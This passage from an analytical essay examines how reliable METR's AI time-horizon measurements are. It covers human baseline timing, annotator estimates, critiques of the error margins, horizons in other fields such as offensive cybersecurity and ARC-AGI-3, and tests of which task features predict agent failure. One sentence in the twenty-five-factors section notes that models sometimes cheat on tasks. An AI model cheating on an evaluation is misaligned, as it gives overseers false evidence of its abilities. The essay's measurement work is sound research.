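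Issue 11 was the simplest task for the maintainers. It asked for simple comments in ten Python files, and they finished it in less than five minutes, while the contractor took 93 minutes. No agent solved it in about 30 attempts. An agent with a half-hour horizon should pass about 80% of five-minute tasks, so the agents did far worse than expected from the maintainers' time, though their failure is unsurprising given the contractor's time.

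The same holds for the four tasks that both groups attempted. Kwa and colleagues give horizons of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 minutes for o1. With these horizons and a typical slope of 0.6 per doubling, METR's curve gives the following average success rates:

| Agent | Predicted from maintainers' time | Predicted from contractors' time | Actual average score |
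|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

Predictions based on contractors' times are within about ten percentage points of the agents' scores, but those based on maintainers' times are far too high. The evidence is thin, with only four tasks and one contractor time for each. Grading by maintainers is also stricter than the automatic tests behind METR's horizons. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would reject about half of the recent agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Strict grading may therefore account for some of the agents' low scores, but it can hardly explain why agents failed every time to write comments that took a maintainer five minutes.

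Contractors and agents both did badly compared with maintainers, for different reasons. The contractors often lacked knowledge, and had to find out what DVC is (a tool that tracks versions of data) or remind themselves what bootstrapping means in statistics. The agents knew these things but lacked context. They had trouble working out how the parts of this particular program fitted together and what a change in one place required elsewhere.

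Contractors' time may therefore match agents' success partly by coincidence. On a task that needs much specialist knowledge but little context, an outsider spends hours reading manuals whose contents the agent already knows, so human time overstates the difficulty for the agent. METR's baseliners spent over a quarter of their time recalling things such as how to set up port forwarding, even though METR had designed the tasks to need little context. Where a task depends mainly on context, human time could understate the difficulty, because a person who has studied a program for an hour may understand it better than an agent that has read every file. All three models in the experiment date from 2024. A later model that navigates large programs better could do much better on Issue 11, even though the issue would take people just as long.

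### Annotators' estimates in SWE-bench Verified

Timing people is expensive, and SWE-bench Verified used cheaper estimates instead. Annotators read each bug report and its solution, then estimated whether the fix would take less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. They had to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the program, so the estimates fall somewhere between a maintainer's time and an outsider's.

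Kwa and colleagues estimated the time for each group of tasks as the geometric mean of the group's lower and upper limits, then had baseliners do six of the tasks. Four came from the shortest group, estimated at 3.9 minutes. These took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the estimate. The other two, from the group of one to four hours, took between two and three hours, close to the estimate of two hours.

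An outsider needs time to learn how a program works, even when the bug is small. That time makes a five-minute repair take several times as long but adds little to a repair of several hours. Annotators who leave it out therefore greatly underestimate short tasks but get long ones about right. Six tasks are too few to determine the size of the error, and part of the error comes from the conversion, since the figure of 3.9 minutes depends on the assumption that the shortest group starts at one minute.

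The error distorts horizons in the same uneven way. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons for six models using their own tasks and using the SWE-bench estimates.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
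| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was 143 days on METR's tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues attribute at least part of this difference to the annotators' estimates.

Anyone who uses the SWE-bench groups to check another measure of difficulty has the same problem. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their BRIDGE estimates of human time against these groups. A good match shows that a method can put tasks in the order the annotators expected, but not that it can predict how many minutes a person would need.

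### Why the horizons are less certain than the trend

METR calculated its published margins of error as if the human times were exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates them to account for uncertainty from variation between people, the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts, and tasks for which METR had only an estimated time.

| Change | Effect on time horizons |
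|---|---|
| Random error in the human times | Margins of error 14% wider |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3 |
| Failed attempts included | Horizons 28% to 47% longer |

Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Random errors in the human times matter little because they mostly cancel out. METR may have timed an unusually slow person on one task and an unusually fast one on the next, but with 228 tasks the average is nearly right. A systematic error does not cancel, and more attempts by the same kind of people would not reveal it. One professional's time commonly differs from another's by a factor of 2.3. If METR's baseliners as a group were slower than the typical professional by that factor, every horizon would be 2.3 times too long, and one reported as five hours should be just over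 two.

Growth rates are safer, because a constant factor cancels out. If all human times are too long by a factor of 2.3, the horizons of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are too long by the same factor, and the ratio between them is still correct. A constant factor also matters little for forecasts. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, which starts from o1 with the horizon doubling every 218 days, AI systems reach a horizon of one working month in about 4.8 years. This would take 0.6 years longer if all horizons were really half as long, but 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

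An error that grows with task length changes the measured growth rate. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-minute tasks but increasingly too short for longer ones, until a task recorded as eight hours really takes 16. These two tasks are 8.9 doublings apart on METR's scale but 9.9 in reality, so a measured doubling time of 200 days would really be about 180. As Kwa points out for METR, the wide range of task lengths limits the effect on the trend, because even a twofold error is small when spread over so many doublings.

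Estimates of recent progress are more vulnerable to errors in the human times, because they cover fewer doublings and depend on the longest tasks. Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, notes that most of these tasks have no measured human time. If researchers' estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The problem has probably grown since, because the November 2026 update added even longer tasks.

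ErnestScribbler points out that stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, a bias that the published data can't confirm or rule out. METR tried to match people with suitable tasks, so it may have given the hard ones to its best people. Counting only successful attempts has a similar effect, since mostly strong people finish hard tasks. In both cases, hard tasks are timed on fast workers and easy tasks on average ones. Long tasks would then look too short compared with short ones, and true progress would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for more data to test this.

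Barry found a bias in the opposite direction. In any set of noisy measurements, the highest values tend to be too high, because some of them are at the top only because of measurement error. The longest tasks in METR's range are therefore probably shorter, on average, than recorded, which inflates the horizons of the few models that get near the top of the range. Barry first capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

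Barry then tried simulation and extrapolation, which adds extra noise to the human times, measures how far the horizons move, and extrapolates back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, a drop of 36%. For models older than Claude Opus 4.5, it did not change substantially. The 80% horizons mostly rose, by 9% for Opus 4.6. Barry stresses that the method is very uncertain, and he can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

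His correction is about as large as the one for failed attempts but has the opposite sign. For a model near the top of METR's range, it isn't clear whether the published horizon is too long or too short.

### Witkin's case against the baselines

Witkin concludes from these problems that METR's graph "cannot be saved". He first criticizes the sample. After METR excluded failures, about three successful attempts per task remained, many by the same individuals and all by people from METR's professional circle. METR still described the results as the time that tasks take "humans".

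He also objects to the hourly pay, because people who worked slowly earned more. Only one person per task could win the bonus for speed, so he thinks most baseliners had a reason to take their time. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a baseliner who finished early could start another METR task at the same hourly rate, and the bonus for success did not depend on the time taken. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite temptation, to guess or give up quickly, which would remove slow successes from the data and make the recorded times shorter. Timing a comparable group under a different pay scheme would settle the question, but nobody has done so.

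Witkin's main evidence that the times are too long comes from METR's paper, which reports the minutes spent on instructions and that maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. He argues that if a task takes a baseliner five hours and an engineer with the right experience one hour, calling it a five-hour task is misleading when the question is how much engineering work an agent can replace.

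This is a strong objection for an employer deciding whether an agent can take over an experienced engineer's work, but it has less force when human time is used to predict whether an agent will succeed. An agent, like a contractor, starts a task without experience of the company or the program, and in METR's experiment the contractors' times were much better predictors than the maintainers'. METR says in its paper that its horizons may correspond better to the labour of someone with little context. Short public descriptions of the results usually leave this out.

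METR did not comment on the essay before publication. Kwa's January 2026 note responds to criticisms of the time horizon in general. He concedes that baseliners' skill matters, since top engineers would be faster, and that different conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. He writes that METR did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result because task design and timing were so expensive. He defends the growth rate and says that adding random noise to the human times barely changed it.

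Witkin anticipates this defence and doubts that the errors are the same at every length. He suggests that long tasks might turn out much shorter for people with the right expertise, while very short tasks can't shrink much. Progress would then be slower than METR reports. The few available measurements suggest instead that short tasks shrink more. Maintainers were 14 to 19 times faster than contractors on the three five-minute tasks but less than six times faster on the 20-minute one. In SWE-bench Verified, the assumption that the engineer knew the program made the short tasks about eight times shorter and left the long ones nearly unchanged, which made the trend steeper. These comparisons involve ten tasks, none of which took a contractor longer than three hours, so Witkin could still be right about tasks that take a day or more.

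He is right that METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the human times. He expected that uncertainty to be enormous and argued that nobody could calculate it properly from such a sample. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis supports him only in part. The random error was small, but the sample can't show how far METR's baseliners as a group differ from other professionals, and that difference could change the horizons by a factor of two or more.

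In the comments below the essay at Transformer, a reader objected that the graph clearly contains some information and asked Witkin for concrete predictions about what a better sample would show. Witkin replied that the graph should not change anyone's mind, except that of someone who still doubts that AI is improving at software engineering at all. That goes too far, because a single attempt is usually within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 100,000. Errors of this size can't hide the difference between a one-minute task and a ten-hour one. Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time is a good guide to difficulty over the whole range, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But the errors are large enough that a task recorded as two hours may really be shorter than one recorded as one hour.

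## How the link with human time differs between fields of work

Nearly all the tasks that METR timed involve software or machine learning research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to mathematics, science questions, computer use, driving and video. METR took nine existing benchmarks with published scores for many models and found or estimated how long the tasks take people, rather than timing people or running agents on a new set of tasks. Some of these benchmarks test models that answer questions without tools, so the results concern language models in general as well as agents.

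### Horizons from published scores

When a benchmark has results for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR fits its usual S-shaped curve and estimates both a time horizon and a slope. For multiple-choice questions, it adds the chance of guessing correctly, so the curve levels off at 25% for questions with four options instead of falling to zero.

Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. In those cases, METR assumes a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and finds the horizon that makes the predicted average match the published score. The result can depend heavily on the assumed slope.

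| Assumed slope | Horizon that fits a score of 80% |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.7 hours |
| 0.6 | 2.3 hours |
| 1.2 | 1.3 hours |

If the agent passed 50%, the horizon would be 20 minutes whatever the slope. The method is therefore most reliable for agents that pass about half of a benchmark. On METR's tasks, its estimates were usually within 25% of the original horizons, but this is a favourable test because the assumed slope comes from those same tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems with a much steeper slope, the method overestimated the horizon of the strong model o4-mini.

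| Field | Benchmarks | Source of the human times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | LiveCodeBench | Rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes for easy, medium or hard problems | Horizon of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | A METR researcher's own times; the length of the exam | Same range |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Times of two experts per question | Same range |
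| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | Recordings of people doing the tasks | Horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Distance divided by an assumed speed | Horizon doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Length of the video | No meaningful horizon |

For driving, METR counts an hour without the driver taking over as success at a one-hour task. If drivers take over once an hour on average and the chance of a takeover is constant over time, the 50% horizon is ln 2 hours, or about 42 minutes.

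The human times behind the table are much rougher than those for METR's own tasks, and they don't all measure the same thing. On some benchmarks, METR divides the time by the share of people who succeed, to estimate how much work it takes to get one correct answer. For the last question of the AIME, an American mathematics exam, it assumes that one test-taker in ten succeeds, so if the question takes 30 minutes, it counts as five hours. METR doesn't make this correction on its own tasks, which may make its software horizons look short by comparison. The correction also makes the exam's human times depend partly on how often people fail, so a close link with models' success is less surprising there than on tasks that METR simply timed.

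### Where human time predicted little

METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if the slope is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a slope of 0.25, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.25, or 1.28, compared with 1.82 at METR's typical slope of 0.6. An agent's 50% horizon at a slope of 0.25 is 47 times as long as its 80% horizon, so a small error in the measured success rate can change the horizon by a large factor.

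Video-MME is the clearest case of a weak link between video length and difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Its odds of failure rose by a factor of about 1.15 with each doubling of length, so they only roughly doubled over more than five doublings. Length also made little difference on LVBench, and on LongVideoBench models usually scored lower on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds.

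METR considered whether long irrelevant stretches of video were hiding a link between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, whose annotators had marked the segments needed for each answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that questions about long videos need no more steps of reasoning than questions about short ones. But video length is a poor measure of human time, because a person with a video player can skip ahead. The results are therefore evidence against video length as a predictor of difficulty, and human time might have predicted it better.

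The same caution applies to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The model o1's success did not correlate significantly with a job's price, but price reflects more than the hours a job takes.

GPQA Diamond more directly challenges the use of human time to predict difficulty, because experts recorded how long they spent on its questions. Human time appeared to predict the results of GPT-4 Turbo fairly well, but not those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the sample is small, and the questions cover a narrow range of human times. METR also suggests that some of the answer keys may be wrong. A model that can answer almost every valid question would fail mainly on the faulty ones, which may take humans any amount of time, so its success rate would barely depend on human time.

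LiveCodeBench shows the opposite pattern: success falls faster than METR's usual slope predicts. METR's rule of thumb is that hard problems take people five times as long as easy ones, which implies a slope of roughly 1.4. The ratio would have to be about 40 to match the usual slope. METR suspects that the hard problems differ from the easy ones in more than length. A 40-minute contest problem may need an idea that an 8-minute one doesn't, while a longer programming job may just have more parts.

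### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, researchers have applied METR's method several times with different human timings. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five benchmarks whose tasks take experts an estimated half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Many of the estimates were anchored to the fastest team's time in hacking contests. In a discussion of the study, Peters agreed that this could largely explain why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

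Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, later worked with ten security professionals and used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that its 50% horizons were 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would triple in the nine months between the two publications, from 6 minutes to about 18. The remaining tenfold difference probably comes mostly from differences in the tasks, the human times and the agents' setup. The setup alone can have a large effect, since GPT-5.3 Codex reached 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens (pieces of text) per task instead of two million.

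In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used self-contained tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that 80% horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period.

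Neither AISI's 80% horizons nor Lyptus's 50% horizons determine a slope. For Sonnet 4.5, a slope of 0.6 would imply a 50% horizon of 79 minutes, and a slope of 1.2 would imply 36 minutes. AISI's earlier trend provides indirect evidence that the slope probably stayed about the same as models improved, because in November 2025 its estimated doubling time was eight months at both the 50% and 80% success rates, which would keep the ratio between the two horizons constant.

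AISI's self-contained security tasks can't be used to estimate a slope for the strongest models. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 passed five of these on every attempt, and Claude Mythos Preview passed all six. Results were weaker on a longer security operation, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten.

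### Why short tasks stay unautomated

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails if AI systems can do hour-long tasks. It gives three reasons.

Horizons depend on the field. By one speculative calculation, chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days, but this did not imply similar horizons in other work. Tasks on OSWorld, where an agent operates ordinary desktop software, took people a median of about 112 seconds, yet the best system in early 2025 passed only 42.5% of them. METR's comparison a few months later also supported the view that horizons vary by field, though the gap in computer use has since narrowed. On the later benchmark OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% while working for about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

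Epoch's second reason is reliability. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 fails about one in six ten-minute tasks, which is too many for work that nobody checks. This reason has weakened, at least for software. At the same slope, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would fail about 1% of ten-minute tasks. The true rate may be higher, because agents sometimes fail trivial tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

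Third, real tasks depend on other work and on information the agent lacks. To answer an email about a job, for example, the agent has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a conversation, it has to know what the two people said. Giving it this information might require companies to record meetings, which raises privacy problems.

This explains well why emails remain unautomated, but it doesn't show that human time is a bad predictor. A reply that takes ten minutes for the person who had the conversation might take a stranger hours, because they must first find out what to write, and they might not manage it at all. METR bases its horizons on the times of such outsiders. In its experiment with its own code, outsiders' times predicted agents' results far better than insiders' times did. Epoch's example is therefore mainly evidence against applying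 the horizons to insiders' times.

Lack of automation is also an uncertain sign of difficulty, because an agent may be able to do a task that nobody has given it. Epoch cites a survey in which 27% of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Most of them said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their job, while 14% said they didn't understand how to use the tools.

### ARC-AGI-3

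A lack of company knowledge can't explain why agents fail on ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, presses a key or selects a cell, and then sees how the grid changed. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that players would have to reason instead of relying on what they know.

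Ten members of the public tried each game in ARC-AGI-3. Not everyone could finish every game, but the ARC Prize Foundation kept only games that at least two people finished. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. By METR's curve, an agent with that horizon should pass about 98% of tasks that take people 8.1 minutes, but the model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

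This score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the foundation divides a typical successful player's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. An agent that completed only the first of five levels in every game, with three times as many actions as the human, would score 0.7%. The foundation also stops agents after five times the human number of actions. Weak agents therefore score lower than they would on a simple pass rate for each level, but no scoring rule could raise these results to the 98% that the curve predicts.

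The scores then rose within months, while the games stayed the same.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize lists the 100% result for November, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November figure for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

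The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one preserves its internal reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with reasoning effort set to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard setup at maximum effort. Much of the games' difficulty for Astra therefore came from the standard setup. But better memory can't explain the whole rise, because scores in the standard setup also went from almost zero to 62.7% in six months.

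### Training, perception and recall

Poor visual perception could explain why tasks that are quick for people are hard for agents. On OSWorld, more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. However, horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's text instead of looking at a picture. In ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a special scaffold and 97.1% with Duke University's, so it could evidently get the information it needed from the grid. But the Duke scaffold lets the model analyse earlier grids with code, which may have compensated for weak perception. Astra's results are better evidence against this explanation, because the adapted setup preserves more of its earlier work without giving it a clearer view of the game.

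Training data also explains some of the differences between fields. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and where answers can be checked exactly. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. METR similarly points out that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. This explanation is hard to test because the fields with long horizons tend to have both plentiful data and automatic scoring.

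A high score on ARC-AGI-3 can come from preparing a system for this kind of game. The winners of both its contests were built for the games. A small neural network that learned which actions change the screen won the preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, though on only three hidden games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the full competition in December 2026 with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored in the standard setup. The foundation keeps most of the games private and made them unlike the public ones, which makes memorisation unlikely but doesn't rule out practice on large numbers of similar games. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how much such practice contributed to Astra's improvement.

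Models' speed at recall and calculation may explain why horizons are long in some fields. For the MATH benchmark, for example, Thomas Kwa timed himself without a calculator, so the human times include arithmetic that a model can do quickly. Epoch notes that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. ARC-AGI-3 has almost nothing to look up, so people spend most of their eight minutes working out rules and planning moves. Eight minutes of that work could easily be harder for a model than an hour of programming that consists partly of reading documentation. This explains the low scores in March better than the high ones in September, when the games still contained nothing to recall.

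### From one field to another

Growth rates are more similar across fields than horizons are. In early 2025, the horizons for software and computer use differed by a factor of 40 to 100, which is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at the rate METR found. Yet horizons in the two fields grew at similar speeds, as they later did in software and cybersecurity. The same general-purpose models are used in all these fields, so a better model tends to improve results in several at once. Tesla's driving system, which improved much more slowly, is a separate product.

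Even a growth rate shared across fields can fail to predict progress on a kind of task that current models can hardly do at all. ARC-AGI-3 scores went from under 1% to over 60% in half a year, which the steady doubling of time horizons in software did not predict. To predict success in a new field, researchers need human times and agents' results for tasks of several lengths from that field, because they have to estimate the slope as well as the horizon. If the slope is close to zero, as with video length, an agent's overall success rate is more informative than any horizon.

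## Testing other task features with human time held constant

GPT-5 always passed a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks and always failed another third, so something other than length must explain the difference. To look for it, researchers predict each task's success rate from its human completion time, then check whether tasks with a certain feature have lower residuals (actual success minus predicted success) than tasks without it.

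Suppose agents pass 63% of the tasks that come with tests and 34% of those that don't. The tasks with tests are mostly shorter, so METR's curve predicts 59% for them and 41% for the others, leaving residuals of +4 and −7 percentage points. Length accounts for 18 points of the 29-point gap, and the other 11 could be due to the tests.

This method controls for task length only as accurately as human time has been measured. METR found that one person's time can differ from a task's typical time by a factor of three. For a task at an agent's time horizon, an error that large changes the predicted success rate from 50% to 28% or 72%. A task can therefore have a residual of 22 percentage points in either direction only because the person METR timed was unusually fast or slow.

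Errors in the human times can also make a feature look important when it isn't. Suppose vague tasks usually take longer than clear ones, and METR has recorded one of each as taking an hour. The vague task is more likely to have been timed on an unusually fast person, so its true length is probably greater. Agents will do worse on it because it is longer, but the regression will show this as an effect of vagueness.

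Fitting a curve for human time first and then testing other features on the residuals underestimates the effect of features correlated with human time. If vague tasks take humans longer and are also harder for agents, the curve already includes part of the harm from vagueness, so the residuals show less of it. In a linear regression done this way, the estimated effect is only 75% of the true effect for a feature whose correlation with human time is 0.5.

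Nguyen and Fithian found that agents' success rates are flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so agents will tend to do worse than METR's curve predicts on the shorter tasks in this range and better on the longer ones. Any feature that is more common among the shorter or the longer tasks will then seem to predict difficulty. This is mainly a problem for older models.

### METR's messiness score

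In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used residuals to test whether agents do worse on tasks that resemble real work. They chose 16 properties that they expected to affect agents and to be more common in real work than in their own tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of these properties it has, from 0 to 16. The properties include putting the agent in a novel situation, limiting a resource such as the number of attempts, requiring coordination in real time, taking place in a changing environment and coming from a real-world setting.

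Agents did worse on messy tasks than the length of the tasks predicted. Kwa and colleagues measure this with a residual, which is the gap between actual and predicted success divided by predicted success. Each extra point of messiness lowered the residual by 0.081, so a task with a predicted success rate of 50% drops to about 46% with one more point and to about 30% with five more. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, success falls from 50% to 30% when a task takes people 2.7 times as long.

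Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation in the residuals (R² = 0.251, a correlation of −0.5). That is a strong relationship for such a crude score, which gives real-time coordination no more weight than having a real-world source. But METR had few short tasks with high messiness scores, so the result is little evidence of whether messiness makes a ten-minute task harder.

The tasks were also much tidier than most real work. Their average messiness score was 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper. If their line continued to those scores, the success rate would be 47% to 96% lower than on an average METR task of the same length. That range is too wide to be much use, and no task in the data scored high enough to test whether the line continues that far.

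Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a messier and a tidier group and found similar trends over time in both. Agents had lower success rates on the messier group, but their progress on it showed no sign of levelling off. If this continues, agents will reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve at a similar pace. At the doubling time of 207 days that METR measured in 2025, agents would take about ten months to make up for a penalty equivalent to making a task 2.7 times as long.

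This supports using the trend to forecast performance on somewhat messier software tasks, but not on research or management. Even in the messier group, a program could score every task, and no task had more than half of the 16 properties. Agents could improve steadily on such tasks and still make little progress on problems that require an original idea.

Kwa and colleagues also noticed in records of failed runs that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information. This suggests that some of the 16 properties matter more than others, but records of failures alone can't show how often agents succeed under the same conditions, and a single total for all 16 can't show which ones matter.

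### Twenty-five factors, one at a time

In mid-2026, a researcher working with METR's task data tested individual task features. The analysis drew partly on Ryan Greenblatt's claim that agents perform best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need little novel thinking. If he is right, agents should succeed more often on these tasks than on others that take humans the same amount of time.

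The researcher had GPT-5.4 grade the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, and left out the SWAA tasks because recent models almost always pass them. GPT-5.4 worked inside each task's environment with the tools an agent would have. It read the instructions, looked through the files and any scoring code, and answered about 25 mostly yes-or-no questions.

| Factor | When the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Cheap exact check | The agent can find out its exact score cheaply and as often as it likes |
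| Diagnostic feedback | The agent gets error messages or other useful information besides a score |
| No backtracking | The agent is unlikely to have to abandon a partly working solution |
| Only known approaches | The agent can succeed by combining methods it already knows |
| Many small parts | The longest part takes an expert less than 5% of the total time |
| Easy handover | A series of experts could finish the task in the usual total time, each working for a tenth of it |
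| Close to training data | The task resembles those on which companies probably train their models |

Some factors combined several others. One was true if the agent could estimate its score with little effort and needed no new ideas. Another was true if the agent could improve its work in small steps using known methods, or if the solution was so routine that no such steps were needed.

The researcher then calculated residuals for two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6), and averaged them for each task. For each factor, the researcher measured its correlation with these averages, the difference in mean residual between tasks with and without the factor, and how well it predicted whether a task was harder or easier than expected. Before running the full analysis, the researcher tried the questions on a small subset of tasks and registered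 three factors as the most promising.

Almost all the results were null. The three promising factors had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and the direction of one effect was opposite to the one expected. Of the other factors, just "only known approaches" had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of the three measures.

These results include a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. With 25 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 72% even if no factor matters. The correction reduces this chance by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.2%. It is stricter than necessary when factors overlap, as these do. But even without it, few factors were significant, and some of those had the opposite sign from the one expected.

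The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others, and gives several reasons to doubt the null result. GPT-5.4 did not see model solutions, which might have helped it judge how much original thought a task needed. Yes-or-no answers lose information about factors that vary by degree. Some success rates may also be wrong. A model that cheats gets zero even on a task it could have solved honestly, and some tasks depend on websites that have changed since METR timed people. Using a different formula for the residuals, which adjusts for the chance variation expected at each success rate, made no meaningful difference.

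The researcher guesses, from reading records of runs, that agents do best on tasks close to their training data and on tasks where they can improve a score step by step. The analysis did not clearly support either idea.

### How both results can be right

A total can predict difficulty well even if none of its parts does. Suppose METR's 16 properties were independent, equally common and equally harmful. If their total had a correlation of −0.5 with the residuals, each property would have a correlation of only −0.125. In a set of 150 tasks, a factor needs a correlation of about 0.24 to be significant after a correction for 25 tests, and about 0.13 without the correction. The second analysis would probably miss nearly all of the 16 properties, although together they would explain a quarter of the variation in the residuals.

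The combined factors in the 2026 analysis don't solve this problem, because most of them require several conditions at once. A task that meets two of three conditions counts the same as one that meets none, whereas a messiness score would distinguish them. Adding up the 2026 factors would allow a closer comparison with METR's analysis.

Kwa and colleagues also tested different models, from GPT-2 to o3, while all four models in the later study were released in late 2025 or early 2026. Stronger agents pass most short tasks, which leaves less variation in success for other features to explain. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, Claude Opus 4.6 should pass about 90% of one-hour tasks, so it can't beat the prediction by more than 10 points on any of them. The longest tasks are the most informative, but METR has few of them, and most lack measured human times.

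Some properties that mattered for older agents may also have stopped mattering. Clear error messages, for example, matter more for a model that repeats failed commands than for one that can work out what went wrong. The available analyses can't show whether this change happened, because they differ in the factors they test as well as in the models. Applying the 16 messiness questions to the newest agents would show whether it did.

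METR's choice of tasks makes feedback particularly hard to study. Every task in the original set has automatic scoring, and an agent can usually check at least part of its work on a task that a program can score. Suppose being able to check the work raises success by 20 points, and residuals vary by about 30 points from task to task. If half of 150 tasks allow checking, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 5 points and is easy to detect, but if all but eight allow it, the standard error is 11 points and the effect could easily be mistaken for chance.

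The null result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that feedback matters. It is stronger evidence against the idea that a few yes-or-no questions about each of METR's tasks would explain most of the variation in agent success that human time doesn't explain. If one factor had determined which two-hour tasks agents pass, even this analysis would probably have found it.

### Tasks that call for judgement

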